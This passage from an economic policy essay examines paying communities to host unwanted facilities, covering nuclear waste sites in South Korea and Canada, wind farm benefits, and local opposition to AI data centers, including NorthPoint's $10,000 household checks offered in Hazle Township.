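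Many of the islanders favored the repository. They had heard that each household might get 300 to 500 million won, or roughly $250,000 to $420,000 at the time, and a minister encouraged their hopes. At the end of July the cabinet ruled out direct cash payments and said the government would support the region through development projects. The islanders who had wanted the repository for the money then had little reason to defend it.

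Protests had already begun on the mainland before the cash was withdrawn, so the withdrawal did not cause the revolt. Most of the county's people lived on the mainland, and nobody there had expected a check of that size. They were angriest that the governor had applied without asking them. Over the following months they held nightly candlelight vigils and kept their children out of school, and a crowd beat the governor badly enough to put him in the hospital. The government sent in thousands of riot police. In February 2004 residents organized their own vote. About 72 percent of voters took part, and 92 percent of them rejected the repository. The government did not recognize the result, but it gave up on the site later that year.

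In the next attempt, the government dropped spent fuel from the plan, and a 2005 law barred it from building spent fuel facilities in whichever area took the other waste. The law also set the compensation in advance at 300 billion won (then about $290 million) plus a fee on the waste delivered. The winner would also get the headquarters of the state nuclear power company and a proton accelerator, a large research machine. A local government could apply only with its council's consent, and it then had to hold a referendum. Among the places where a majority voted yes, the one with the highest share of yes votes would win.

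On November 2, 2005, voters approved hosting the repository in all four places that held a vote, with 89.5 percent in favor in Gyeongju, 84.4 percent in Gunsan, 79.3 percent in Yeongdeok and 67.5 percent in Pohang. The repository went to Gyeongju, an ancient capital that already had nuclear reactors on its coast.

The size of the payment does not explain Gyeongju's support for the repository. Divided among the city's 270,000 or so residents, 300 billion won comes to a little over $1,000 each, a tiny fraction of what the islanders of Wido had hoped for. The money went to the city, so no household had to put a price on its own consent. Competition with other towns may also have helped. In the siting auctions that economists designed, towns compete by asking for less money. Here the payment was fixed and towns competed by showing enthusiasm, so a yes vote could feel like supporting one's own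 town against a rival. Residents could also reason that a repository three other places wanted was unlikely to be as dangerous as opponents claimed, which would counter the impression that compensation is a sign of harm.

Competition also has drawbacks. Local officials campaigned hard for a yes vote, and more than a third of the voters in Gyeongju and Gunsan registered for absentee ballots, which led critics to accuse officials of pressing people to sign up. A contest decided by the share of yes votes also rewards towns for silencing opponents. The vote selected a site where weak rock and groundwater delayed construction by years, and the repository began taking waste underground only in 2015.

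Because so many things changed at once, comparing the two cases cannot show which change mattered most. It does rule out the simplest version of the bribe effect, in which any offer of money for nuclear waste repels people, and the simplest version of Coase's theorem, in which the size of the payment decides the outcome.

### Ignace and South Bruce

Canada provides a closer comparison because one organization used the same process in two places. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear power companies set up and fund, invited communities to express interest in hosting a deep repository for spent fuel, and twenty-two did. Over the next decade it dropped most of them, some for their geology and some for weak local support. Communities could withdraw until they signed a final agreement, and the organization paid for their own advisers and studies during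 the process.

By 2024 the two remaining candidates were Ignace, a former mining town of about 1,200 people in northwestern Ontario, and South Bruce, a farming municipality of nearly 6,000 in the south of the province. Each negotiated a hosting agreement before its residents voted, so voters could see the terms.

| | Ignace | South Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the municipality if chosen | About C$170 million over some 80 years | About C$418 million over 138 years |
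| The same, per resident per year | About C$1,800 | About C$500 |
| Location of the site | Forest some 40 km from the town | Farmland within the municipality |
| Vote in 2024 | 77 percent yes, among 640 voters | 51.2 percent yes, a margin of 78 votes |

South Bruce's total was larger, but Ignace would get over three times as much per resident each year. An economist would expect Ignace's higher payment per resident and smaller harm to produce a larger share of yes votes, and Ignace did have the larger share. Because both differences favored Ignace, comparing the two communities can't show how much each one mattered. Ignace also had more reason to want any employer because it had lost its mines, while farmers in South Bruce worried about what buyers would think of food grown near nuclear waste.

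The site near Ignace lies outside the township's borders. The larger town of Dryden, on the other side of the site, had no equivalent say, and neither did towns along the roads or railways that would carry the fuel. A payment to Ignace therefore buys the consent of people who would bear only part of the risk, which makes a 77 percent vote easier to get.

The organization did treat one other community's consent as essential. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a First Nation whose reserve is closer to the site than Ignace is, voted in November 2024 to let the project go on to detailed study, and the organization chose the site ten days later. The First Nation did not regard its vote as final approval and is running its own assessment under its own laws. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, says the site is on its territory and asked a court to review the choice.

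In 2026 the project is still being planned. The organization has submitted its first description of the project for federal impact assessment, and it needs a license before it can build. It expects construction to start in the 2030s and the first fuel to arrive in the early 2040s. The Ignace agreement survived a vote, but nobody will know for a long time whether the payments will keep people content once spent fuel starts arriving by truck or train.

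### What wind developers paid, and where

Wind farms offer many more cases, though each involves a smaller harm. In *Good Neighbours, Public Relations and Bribes*, Cass, Walker and Devine-Wright (2010) interviewed people who worked on renewable energy in Britain and studied projects around the country, gathering the views of developers, politicians, activists, consultants and residents. Everyone seemed to accept that communities should receive some benefit. But residents were ambivalent about the benefits and the developers' reasons for offering them, and how to provide them remained contentious.

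Cass and colleagues also mention that some people did not know of the benefits or did not acknowledge them. A fund cannot win the votes of people who have never heard of it, or offend them, so comparing villages with and without funds would understate both the good and the harm that an offer does to people who notice it.

American developers pay less often. In *Winds of fortune*, Kreider, Brush and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of the 1,047 US wind projects with at least ten standing turbines had given their communities a voluntary benefit. They counted agreements, funds, payments to local governments, donations and nonmonetary help, but not taxes or rent to landowners, which nearly every project pays. They searched news reports, company pages, social media and government records for each project, then emailed the developers and local officials.

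Researchers found a benefit at 333 projects, or 31.8 percent of those studied. The share rose from 27.7 percent of projects that began operating in 2005 to 42.3 percent of those that began in 2023. Part of this rise may only reflect lost evidence of older benefits, since companies take down old web pages and officials forget. Some of the recent gifts were also responses to the Covid pandemic.

Of the wind projects under 30 megawatts, 12.9 percent provided a benefit, compared with 44.6 percent of those of at least 264 megawatts. But the share was 36.6 percent for the 30 projects above 350 megawatts, and only one of the six largest provided any benefit. The counties that host those 30 projects have about 7 people per square kilometer, compared with 27 for all projects. Developers in such sparsely populated places have few neighbors to persuade or compensate.

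Geography made a bigger difference. In the Far West, 12.7 percent of projects gave a benefit, compared with 18 of 23 (78 percent) in New England. Kreider and colleagues attribute New England's figure to Maine, which requires a package of community benefits for wind projects on certain kinds of land. If they are right, a state law did more to bring about payments than anything else they measured, as one would expect from the statutory schemes in Germany and Denmark.

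The counties that received benefits were slightly poorer, with a median household income of about $63,100 against $65,000, and whiter, at 83.4 percent against 79.5 percent. Some earlier studies found stronger opposition to wind power in whiter and more Republican places, so Kreider and colleagues suggest that developers may pay where they expect opposition, though they call this speculation. The racial difference supports this idea only weakly, because the share of white residents no longer predicts a benefit in a statistical model that accounts for region. The apparent link may exist only because New England is both very white and subject to Maine's law. Higher Republican vote shares and poverty rates still predict a benefit.

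According to a remark near the end of the study, most of the benefits the researchers found began after the wind farm was already running. This is at odds with the idea that the money buys consent, because the benefits came too late to influence the permit unless the developer had promised them earlier. They may have been meant to keep neighbors friendly, which is useful to a company that will later want to replace its turbines with taller ones or build again in the next county. The rest of the pattern would look much the same if companies gave more where they had larger budgets.

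### Why success stories mislead

Kreider and colleagues counted only built projects, so their data omit any town that took offense at an offer and drove the company away. They expect information about such offers to be hard to find because companies take down the websites of failed projects. Companies also have little reason to publicize rejected offers, and towns that refused have no agreement to file.

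Even a complete list would run into the problem that Bénabou and Tirole noticed, that payments go mainly where people are reluctant. Suppose developers propose 200 projects, half in willing towns and half in reluctant ones. Payment raises the chance of approval from 80 to 90 percent in the willing towns and from 30 to 40 percent in the reluctant ones. Developers offer it in 20 willing towns and 80 reluctant ones. On average, 50 of the 100 projects with payment would be approved, compared with 70 of the 100 without it, even though payment makes approval more likely in both kinds of town.

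| | Offered payment | Of these, approved | Not offered payment | Of these, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing towns | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| Reluctant towns | 80 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| All towns | 100 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

Half of the projects with payment go ahead, compared with 70 percent of those without it, so payment looks harmful although it helped everywhere. Looking only at finished projects would be even less informative. Of the 120 that went ahead, 50 had payments, or 42 percent. If payment had made no difference, the figure would have been 40 out of 110, or 36 percent, so nobody could tell from a single number near 40 percent whether payment had helped.

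The nuclear waste cases have the opposite bias, because the towns volunteered. The four Korean localities that voted in 2005 were the ones whose leaders and councils already wanted the repository, and Ignace and South Bruce were the last two remaining of 22 volunteers. The 77 percent vote in Ignace shows that such an offer can work in one town, but it is weak evidence of how a town chosen by a company would respond.

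Payment also rarely comes without other terms. Gyeongju got a referendum and a ban on spent fuel along with its 300 billion won, and Ignace had years of paid advice and the right to withdraw. A survey experiment that changes only the payment may therefore be correct in finding no effect, even if a real town accepts the whole package.

### What the successful cases share

| Case | Who put the place forward | What local people could decide | Result |
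|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, hazardous waste | The developer | Terms, and refusal on limited grounds | No facility |
| Wisconsin, landfills | The operator | Terms, with an arbitrator if talks failed | Negotiated siting of 24 landfills in one study |
| Buan | The county governor, alone | Nothing before the application | Abandoned after mass protest |
| Gyeongju | The city, with its council | Yes or no, by referendum | Open since 2015 |
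| Ignace | The township | Yes or no, and withdrawal before signing | Chosen in 2024, under federal review |

In every successful case, local people had a real part in the decision. Gyeongju and Ignace could refuse the facility. Wisconsin's towns could not be sure of keeping a landfill out, but they could shape it, and they knew the state would still check its safety. Buan's residents could neither refuse the project nor shape it. The Massachusetts case shows that local participation is not enough, at least for a kind of waste that no other state could find a site for either.

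In each successful case, people also knew the terms before they had to commit, and the main payment went to a public body. In Buan, by contrast, the sum was only a rumor, which the cabinet later denied. Paying a public body probably helped keep the offer from looking like a bribe, but the failures do not confirm this, because Massachusetts, which failed, also meant its compensation for the community.

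Familiarity with a facility or its industry, which weakens the signal of harm, was less consistently present in these cases. Gyeongju had lived with reactors for over twenty years, and Wisconsin's operators often wanted to expand a landfill that the neighbors already knew. Ignace had no nuclear industry, but its residents had about fourteen years to learn about the project, which may have the same effect more slowly, and the site was far from any homes.

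Neither Gyeongju's nor Ignace's compensation included a check for each household. Buan was the only one of these places where households expected large cash payments, and they never received an actual offer. These cases therefore don't show whether a public, guaranteed payment to every household would have persuaded Buan to accept a site or Gyeongju to reject one.

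## What AI data centers cost their neighbors, and what opponents object to

A data center bothers its neighbors even when everything is working, because it hums, burns fuel and uses a lot of water and power, whereas a nuclear waste repository frightens people because of what might go wrong. Compensating neighbors for a data center's harms should be fairly easy, since engineers can measure many of them. But some opponents also complain that officials made deals in secret, and others object to AI itself, wherever the data centers are built.

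### How much opposition there is

Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, listed $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones over about two years ending in early 2025 in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) listed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, less than in the first but still about twice the quarterly average for 2025.

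Community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier, according to a count by the climate company Relae reported in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments stopped 11 of them, seven by denying permission and four by zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. Relae counts only cancellations, so its figure is not comparable with Data Center Watch's 45, which includes delays. The opposition has not stopped the construction boom. In October 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the cancellations as real but not the whole story.

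Local governments are also changing who holds the right to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a guide for local officials, reviews 42 local measures, 33 of them from 2026. Fourteen are moratoria, or temporary bans, and 23 are zoning ordinances, many of which require a special permit. Previously, a developer could often build on industrial land by right. A permit requirement gives the community a veto, which it can use to bargain.

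A permanent ban on data centers leaves nothing to negotiate. In June 2026, Monterey Park, California, became the first American city to adopt one by popular vote, with 86 percent in favor. In November, voters in dozens of cities approved bans or other restrictions, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

### What the neighbors bear

Data center noise affects almost only the nearest households. The Federation of American Scientists lists noise, water and utility rates as the three concerns that run through the local measures. But in a survey by the Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy at Caltech, only 5 percent of people named noise as their major concern. Few people live within earshot of a data center, so even if noise is a serious problem for them, they have little effect on the results of a national poll.

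Exhaust from backup generators spreads farther. Some developers also install gas turbines on site because they cannot get enough power from the grid, and the Linde Center warns that these tend to worsen local air quality. The people downwind may live in another town, with no say over the permit. Large batteries can reduce the harm. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026) explains that they can carry a data center through brief disturbances that would otherwise require generators. They can also help the wider grid, but only if the contract says when the operator must make the stored power available.

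American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to Fortune (2026). By 2030, AI could use as much water as 6 to 10 million Americans use at home, or 2 to 3 percent of the population. That is modest for the country, but one data center's share could be a lot for a town's wells. The Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy thinks misleading early reporting may have exaggerated the public's worry about water, but it also reports that Amazon withdrew from a project in Tucson because of local concern about the cooling systems.

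A developer can choose a cooling system that uses less water, but Kassir points out that the choice also affects electricity use. Residents would also need a way to check any promise. Water utilities told the Federation of American Scientists that they cannot compare actual water use with what the developer promised without standard reports from each facility.

Electricity bills are different because the cost is spread across a utility's whole territory. Data centers use about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, more than twice their earlier share, and utilities have to build substations, lines and power plants to serve them. Suppose this costs a utility $100 million a year and the data center's own rates cover $80 million. If the other million customers pay the rest, each pays $20 a year. A host town with 1,000 homes pays only $20,000 of the $20 million, so a developer that refunded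 every household in town would leave 99.9 percent of the cost uncompensated. If the data center instead paid $110 million, it would lower everyone's bills.

A new power line can also cross several towns before it reaches the data center. Households along the route see the pylons, but only those in the host community share in the data center's taxes. Kassir adds that a line built solely to connect a data center does not necessarily improve the grid for anyone else.

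Lower home prices are a harm already counted in dollars, but they are easy to measure badly. The Federation of American Scientists advises officials to allow for losses in the value of homes next to data centers, but it did not analyze those homes when it tracked the taxable value of data centers in six places. Developers often choose growing areas with good power and fiber-optic connections, where prices may be rising anyway. Suppose homes across a county gain 20 percent in five years and those beside a data center gain 12 percent. The neighbors' homes have gained value, but the data center may have cost the owner of a $500,000 house $40,000. A comparison can also overstate the loss if the developer bought cheap land where prices were already lagging.

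The loss of landscape is the hardest harm to price. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more than 25 million square feet (about 570 acres) of data center floor space in operation. In Frederick County, Maryland, the council approved a 2,614-acre data center zone. Residents hoped to overturn it in a referendum, but the state's supreme court blocked the vote. Some might have accepted a good price for the loss of their view of the fields, while others would have refused any sum, like the Germans who would not trade scenery for money.

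### What the town gains, and gives back

The main local gain is tax revenue. In Loudoun, it helped the county cut property taxes by 30 percent over a decade, according to Development Docket (2026), a news summary site. Yet 51 percent of Loudoun voters in a Washington Post-Schar School poll believed data centers were making their tax bills worse. Bills could have risen despite the cut if the 30 percent refers to the tax rate. The owner of a $500,000 house taxed at 1 percent owes $5,000. If the rate falls to 0.7 percent while the house's value rises to $800,000, the owner owes $5,600. Without the rate cut, the bill would have been $8,000, but the owner never receives that larger bill.

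Despite the county's data center revenue, Loudoun's board voted to pause new data center applications, according to a September 2026 headline beside DCD's *Orcadian Energy terminates data center agreement for North Sea gas field*. Loudoun's experience is also a poor guide for other places because the county has been attracting fiber-optic cable since AOL arrived in 1997. A county without that advantage may have to offer tax breaks to compete.

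A tax abatement exempts some or all of a property's added value from tax for a number of years, up to ten under the Texas law that the Federation of American Scientists cites. In Coase's terms, the community makes a side payment to the developer. Some local governments grant an abatement in exchange for a contribution to a "betterment fund." If a developer pays $20 million into such a fund and saves $5 million a year in taxes for ten years, the town gives up $50 million to get $20 million, though residents may hear only about the fund.

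This calculation assumes the developer would have come anyway. If it would have gone elsewhere, the $20 million is a gain. Kassir thinks a faster connection to the grid may be worth more to developers than any abatement, which suggests some towns give up revenue unnecessarily. Much of a data center's value is in its equipment, which some places exempt from tax, so a large investment may add much less to the town's tax base than the announced amount. Kansas offers data centers that cost more than $250 million a 20-year exemption from state and local sales taxes.

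Many voters seem wary of tax breaks for data centers. In Virginia, 67 percent want to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers and 26 percent want to keep it, according to The Spokesman-Review. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent voted to require voters' approval before a data center developer can receive a tax incentive. People who think their town is subsidizing a company may be unimpressed when the company offers to return some of the money.

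When Gallup asked people why they favored a local data center, the most common reason was jobs, mentioned by 55 percent, while 13 percent mentioned tax revenue. But *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites research in which residents thought data centers brought few jobs compared with other industrial projects.

### What people say they object to

Measured opposition to data centers depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of people surveyed in March 2026 opposed building a data center in their area to support AI, but the question offered no neutral answer. In May, Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI labs, asked 6,872 registered voters about a data center near their home. In that poll, 34 percent opposed it, 38 percent supported it, and the rest took neither side, according to Axios'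 *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Only 8 percent of the opponents knew of a data center near their home. Most opponents are therefore objecting to harm they expect rather than harm they have experienced, and many may never receive an offer of compensation.

In April, Gallup asked opponents of AI data centers to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs. Pluribus News reports that 15 percent named higher utility bills, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that 14 percent had a generally negative view of AI.

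AI came up much more often when pollsters suggested it. For Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 1,000 adults imagined a company proposing a data center in their community and ticked everything they would think about. Higher energy or water prices led with 58.8 percent, followed by environmental damage with 50.4 percent and job losses from AI or automation with 43.7 percent. Another option, AI changing society for the worse, drew 36.5 percent. Only about 27 percent ticked local jobs, and about the same share ticked tax revenue. These answers came from supporters as well as opponents. Ticking a box takes less conviction than raising a subject unprompted, so the importance of AI probably lies between the two results.

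The resources a data center uses may matter more to people than any benefit a developer could add. When Public First (2026) had Americans choose between hypothetical data centers, water use was the critical factor, ahead of permanent jobs. By contrast, the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans in which expected quality of life predicted support nearly three times as strongly as any other factor. But quality of life nearly sums up all the other effects, and people who already dislike data centers will naturally expect one to make life worse.

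#### Secret deals

Verasight's poll offered no option about how officials make the decision, so it could not measure anger about secrecy. Koyama and colleagues did find it on Reddit, where they used a language model to sort 798 posts, with over 100,000 comments, by whether each post favored data centers. Resource use accounted for 42.8 percent of the opposing arguments, contested siting processes and secrecy for 34.2 percent, general political opposition for 13 percent, and political and corporate accountability for 8 percent.

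Reddit users don't represent the general public. The researchers also told the model to count a post as opposed if it raised any concern about water or electricity, which probably inflated the share for resources. They grouped comments with the posts they answered, so some comments counted as opposed may have come from people who disagreed with the post. Secrecy still came second, even though the method favored resources.

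According to Kassir, nondisclosure agreements, opaque ownership and fast approvals can hide even basic facts about a project until officials have made the main decisions. Each saves the developer time, but residents then wonder what else the developer is hiding.

#### AI itself

Evidence conflicts on how much opposition to data centers reflects opposition to AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) interprets the experiment Cole reported to mean that people judge landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants on their merits but use data centers to judge the whole AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Salata Institute's survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. His survey came almost a year earlier, before much of the backlash.

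Dislike of AI seems to lower support for data centers. In February 2026, Echelon Insights asked 1,002 voters about a data center in their community, and then whether knowing that it trained AI models would change their minds. Among Republicans, support was 49 percent for a generic data center and 24 percent for an AI data center, according to Davis in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, a column partly funded by a data center company. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for such guardrails, reports a June poll in which opposition fell from 57 to 38 percent when the data center came with AI safety rules.

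But worsening views of AI do not explain why opposition has grown. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent of 1,320 adults opposed new local data centers in June and July, up from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to harm the country barely moved, from 42 to 39 percent. Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic about it than nonusers, but nearly as many opposed a local data center (60 percent, compared with 64 percent). People may have begun to connect data centers with their existing worries about AI. If not, the growth must come from concerns about the buildings or the companies.

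Officials have seen a similar change. Several people told the Federation of American Scientists that complaints used to be about noise, air pollution or distance from homes, but had broadened over the past six to twelve months into opposition to data centers in general. A developer can answer the older complaints by moving a building or quieting its fans.

### Which objections a local payment can reach

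The table sorts the main objections by who bears the harm and what could address them. The last column contains judgments based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Objection | Who bears the harm | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower home prices | Owners near the site | Payment for the measured loss |
| Lost tax revenue | Local taxpayers | A smaller abatement or a larger payment |
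| Noise | Households within earshot | Mitigation, then payment for what remains |
| Generator and turbine exhaust | People downwind, perhaps in other towns | Batteries, cleaner power and limits on running hours |
| Strain on water | Everyone who shares the supply | Less thirsty cooling and public reporting |
| Lost farmland or views | Residents who value them | A different site or design; payment for some residents |
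| Secret deals | Everyone the deal left out | Early disclosure and a real say |
| Higher electricity bills | The utility's customers | Rates that make the data center pay its full cost |
| New power lines | Households along the route | Payment or rerouting, arranged beyond the host town |
| Carbon emissions | Everyone | National or international policy |
| Job losses and other harms from AI | Workers and the public everywhere | National or international policy |

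Paying the host community fully resolves only the first two objections. Money can help with noise and landscape, but only for residents who are willing to sell. It is a poor substitute for preventing exhaust and water problems, since people may reasonably refuse to accept a health risk for cash, and the harm can cross the town line. Money cannot undo a secret decision, and offering it late could confirm residents' suspicions.

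Higher electricity bills are the clearest example of a harm that money could make up for but a local bargain cannot. Lower bills would fully compensate customers, but the town cannot set the utility's rates and has little reason to bargain for customers elsewhere. State regulators could arrange this compensation, and nearly eight in ten registered voters in Virginia want data centers to pay extra fees for the power demand they add, according to Orlando (2026), in *VCU POLL*.

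A town has even less control over carbon emissions and job losses. Fortune cites a Cornell study estimating that by 2030 AI growth could add 24 to 44 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as 5 to 10 million more cars. One town's refusal would hardly change that if the developer built in the next county. Someone who cares only about consequences should therefore accept a modest payment even if she fears that AI will take her daughter's job, because refusing would not save the job.

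For many people, hosting the building may feel like taking part in something wrong, and a larger check then only offers them more money to be complicit. They may also hope that other towns will refuse, since enough refusals could slow the growth of AI. Data Center Watch has found opposition groups in 49 states. A town that accepts payment weakens the wider effort, but the developer compensates only the town, not the people elsewhere who were counting on its refusal.

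## Payments and benefits offered by data center developers

By the fall of 2026, American data center developers had offered their host communities checks, police stations, an animal shelter and a swimming pool with a lazy river. Most of the money has gone to whoever can stop or delay a project, as Coase would have expected, and much less reliably to the people who will live with the noise and the pylons.

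### The $10,000 checks in Hazle Township

In late 2024, people in a gated community in Hazle Township, a former coal-mining area in northeastern Pennsylvania, heard chainsaws. NorthPoint Development, a company from Kansas City, Missouri, was clearing more than 1,200 acres of forest below them for Project Hazelnut, a campus of 15 data center buildings for Amazon. Residents were furious that nobody had warned them, according to eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026). State permits let NorthPoint cut the trees before the township had approved anything, according to *Hazle Township, PA Pauses Data Center Development for Six Months* (2026) by Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes the project.

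The clearing did harm before anyone discussed a price. A neighbor told WVIA (2026), the local public broadcaster, that an appraisal had valued the view from her house at $35,000 to $40,000, and that the view was now gone. An economist would tell her to ignore this loss when she considers an offer, because refusing the money won't bring the trees back, but few people reason that way about a company that cuts down the trees before it offers to pay.

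The township could refuse the project because its zoning did not specifically allow data centers on the site, which meant the zoning hearing board should have considered the project first, as a special exception to the usual rules. Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025) reports that one of its organizers pointed this out at a public meeting. On November 14, 2025, the township supervisors unanimously rejected the application in front of more than 200 residents. NorthPoint appealed to the county court, and about a hundred residents joined the case on the township's side, according to Inside Climate News' *Echoes of the Past in Pennsylvania Coal Towns' Fight Against Data Centers*.

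In May 2026, while the appeal was pending, NorthPoint made its first large offer, a $30 million fund to offset possible increases in residents' utility bills and pay for community projects. The Dallas Post's *Hazle Township data center developer announces community development package* quotes a supervisor who would not comment because of the litigation. The lawsuit kept the people best placed to bargain for the township from discussing the offer in public.

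At the end of May the judge ruled against NorthPoint. eNCA reports that the court halted construction, while Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules* describes a narrower ruling that requires the proposal to go to the zoning hearing board. On June 8 the supervisors voted to suspend parts of the zoning ordinance for 180 days while they wrote rules for data centers.

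Sixteen days later, NorthPoint raised its offer to $165 million. Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* reports that the township would receive $105 million, at $7 million a year for 15 years, for uses such as starting a police force and cutting trash fees. Another $15 million would go to job training, arts, recreation and youth programs. The remaining $45 million would go to about 4,500 households, at $10,000 each, once the first building had its occupancy certificate.

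The offer had grown more than fivefold in about a month, while the township's right to refuse became much more secure. Bargaining theory predicts this, since a seller with a firmer claim can ask for more. The increase also gave residents a reason to think that refusing would bring a larger offer.

The headline figure somewhat overstates the package's value. At 5 percent interest, $7 million a year for 15 years is worth about $73 million today, which brings the total to about $133 million, or $29,500 per household. Even that total assumes the other payments arrive immediately, but no household gets a check until a building is ready to open. NorthPoint has also asked the county for a property tax break on the site, according to The Dallas Post. The break would return some of the money to NorthPoint at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere in the county.

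Alongside the cash, NorthPoint promised to reduce the harm. It would cool the buildings with reclaimed wastewater and use no local drinking water. Noise at the property line would be no louder than a dishwasher, lights would point downward, and the company would conserve two acres for every acre it cleared. A NorthPoint vice president said the buildings would use at most 2.8 million gallons of treated wastewater, and that the project would pay for the pipeline and upgrades to the treatment plant, according to WVIA (2026). If NorthPoint keeps these promises, they may be worth more to the nearest households than the $10,000, though the check got most of the attention.

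#### Why residents call it a bribe

One retired resident told AFP, in a story carried by eNCA, "I call it a bribe." Four days after the announcement, an editorial in the Scranton *Times-Tribune* had called the fund "little more than a bribe," an incentive to look the other way while a company did as it liked. That charge is hard to support under the definitions discussed earlier, because the residents who would get the money hold no office and have no vote on the matter. The zoning hearing board and the supervisors will make the decisions.

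NorthPoint can hope that payments will quiet opposition among residents, who packed the meetings, joined the lawsuit and will elect the next supervisors. If enough of them lose interest, officials will find it easier to approve the project. Breakey and colleagues would recognize the danger that a payment stops people from asking questions, although a flat check to 4,500 households is poorly targeted at silencing the hundred or so who went to court.

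Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher in the gated community, calls the offer a bribe and also "a drop in the bucket" compared with what his house could lose. A larger sum would help with the second complaint, but under the first it would only be a larger bribe. The two complaints may well be consistent, since a payment that falls far short of the loss does not look like compensation, and residents will look for another reason why the company is offering it.

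The flat rate makes the shortfall worse for those closest to the site. The neighbor who lost her view would recover about a quarter of its value, while a household on the far side of the township might lose nothing and collect the same $10,000. If 500 households bore most of the harm, NorthPoint could pay them $45,000 each and the other 4,000 households $5,625 each for the same $45 million. But it would have to decide which households count as close, and a family just outside the boundary would have a new grievance.

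Timing may matter as much as the amount. Breakey and colleagues advise developers to consult first and to discuss harm whenever they discuss money. NorthPoint said its revised proposal drew on residents' comments, but those comments came after the forest had been cut down and the supervisors had refused. To someone who had learned of the project by hearing chainsaws, the checks would have looked like an attempt to undo that refusal.

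#### Those who might take the money

NorthPoint says the project would bring more than 1,300 construction jobs over six years and more than 900 permanent jobs, and calls the package its most direct investment in residents. Residents who support it are harder to find in press coverage. One in six people in the township lives below the poverty line. Fasnacht, despite his objections, said $10,000 is a lot of money for a young couple living paycheck to paycheck.

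The sum happens to equal the median price in the University of Virginia's survey, so the offer would have won over many people if Hazle were typical. No vote or poll has tested whether it did. In a wider survey of the region, 33 percent of residents strongly opposed a data center nearby, the highest share in the state. The other two thirds either favored one or objected less strongly, and few of them are likely to attend a township meeting.

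#### The neighbors across the valley

Residents of neighboring Sugarloaf Township are fighting a high-voltage line that will probably supply the data center. They would see the pylons but are not eligible for the checks. Annie Vinatieri, who has opposed the line for almost two years, told AFP that no amount of money could replace the beauty and tranquillity of the place. Her neighbor Erika Cook may lose part of the woods where her family taps maple trees. A company wants the land for a transmission tower and has begun eminent domain proceedings, which force a sale at an officially assessed price.

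The same project therefore falls under different rules for different land. NorthPoint needs Hazle's permission, so it offers Hazle's households money. The power line can go through without Cook's consent, so she gets whatever the law awards her, and people who only see the line may get nothing. Paying another 1,000 households $10,000 each would add $10 million, or 6 percent, to NorthPoint's package. NorthPoint probably hasn't offered this because Sugarloaf cannot refuse the data center, though Vinatieri's answer suggests that some people there would turn the money down anyway.

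#### Where the project stands

In October 2026 a few idle machines stood on the cleared land, and NorthPoint was still sending letters. The 180-day pause ends on December 5, 2026, and the company would still need the special exception after that. Money may not be the main obstacle by then, because Luzerne County's model ordinance, which township officials were studying, recommends keeping large data centers at least 2,000 feet from homes. According to NorthPoint's letter to residents, the nearest building would be a little more than 1,500 feet from the closest house. If the township adopts the county's distance and applies it to this project, NorthPoint will have to redraw its plans however much it pays.

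### Landowners who sell and neighbors who do not

Elsewhere in Luzerne County, in Salem Township, 194 landowners stand to share about $1.4 billion by selling 4,466 acres for another data center campus. The sale is not yet final. *Salem 3 Clears Big Hurdle* (2026), from the trade newsletter Marcellus Drilling News, reports that the supervisors voted 2-0 on October 27 to more than double the township's data center zone, an expansion the project needed.

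The average is about $7.2 million per owner, or $313,000 an acre. The total had risen from $1.2 billion in June, either because the owners bargained well or because the project had grown. A woman in Cheshire, Ohio, who said she would not leave her house for less than $1 million seemed to be asking for an impossible amount, but that would be a low offer in Salem.

Selling a field doesn't raise the questions that a $10,000 check does, because the owners are selling their own property, each can refuse, and most will presumably move away from the noise. But much of what they are selling is the public's permission to build. If the same land would fetch $10,000 an acre without permission for a data center, it would be worth about $45 million, and 97 percent of the price would come from the zoning. The supervisors' vote would then have created more than $1.3 billion in value, all of which would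 go to 194 owners. Their neighbors would get whatever benefits came from taxes and jobs, but they would also have to live with the noise.

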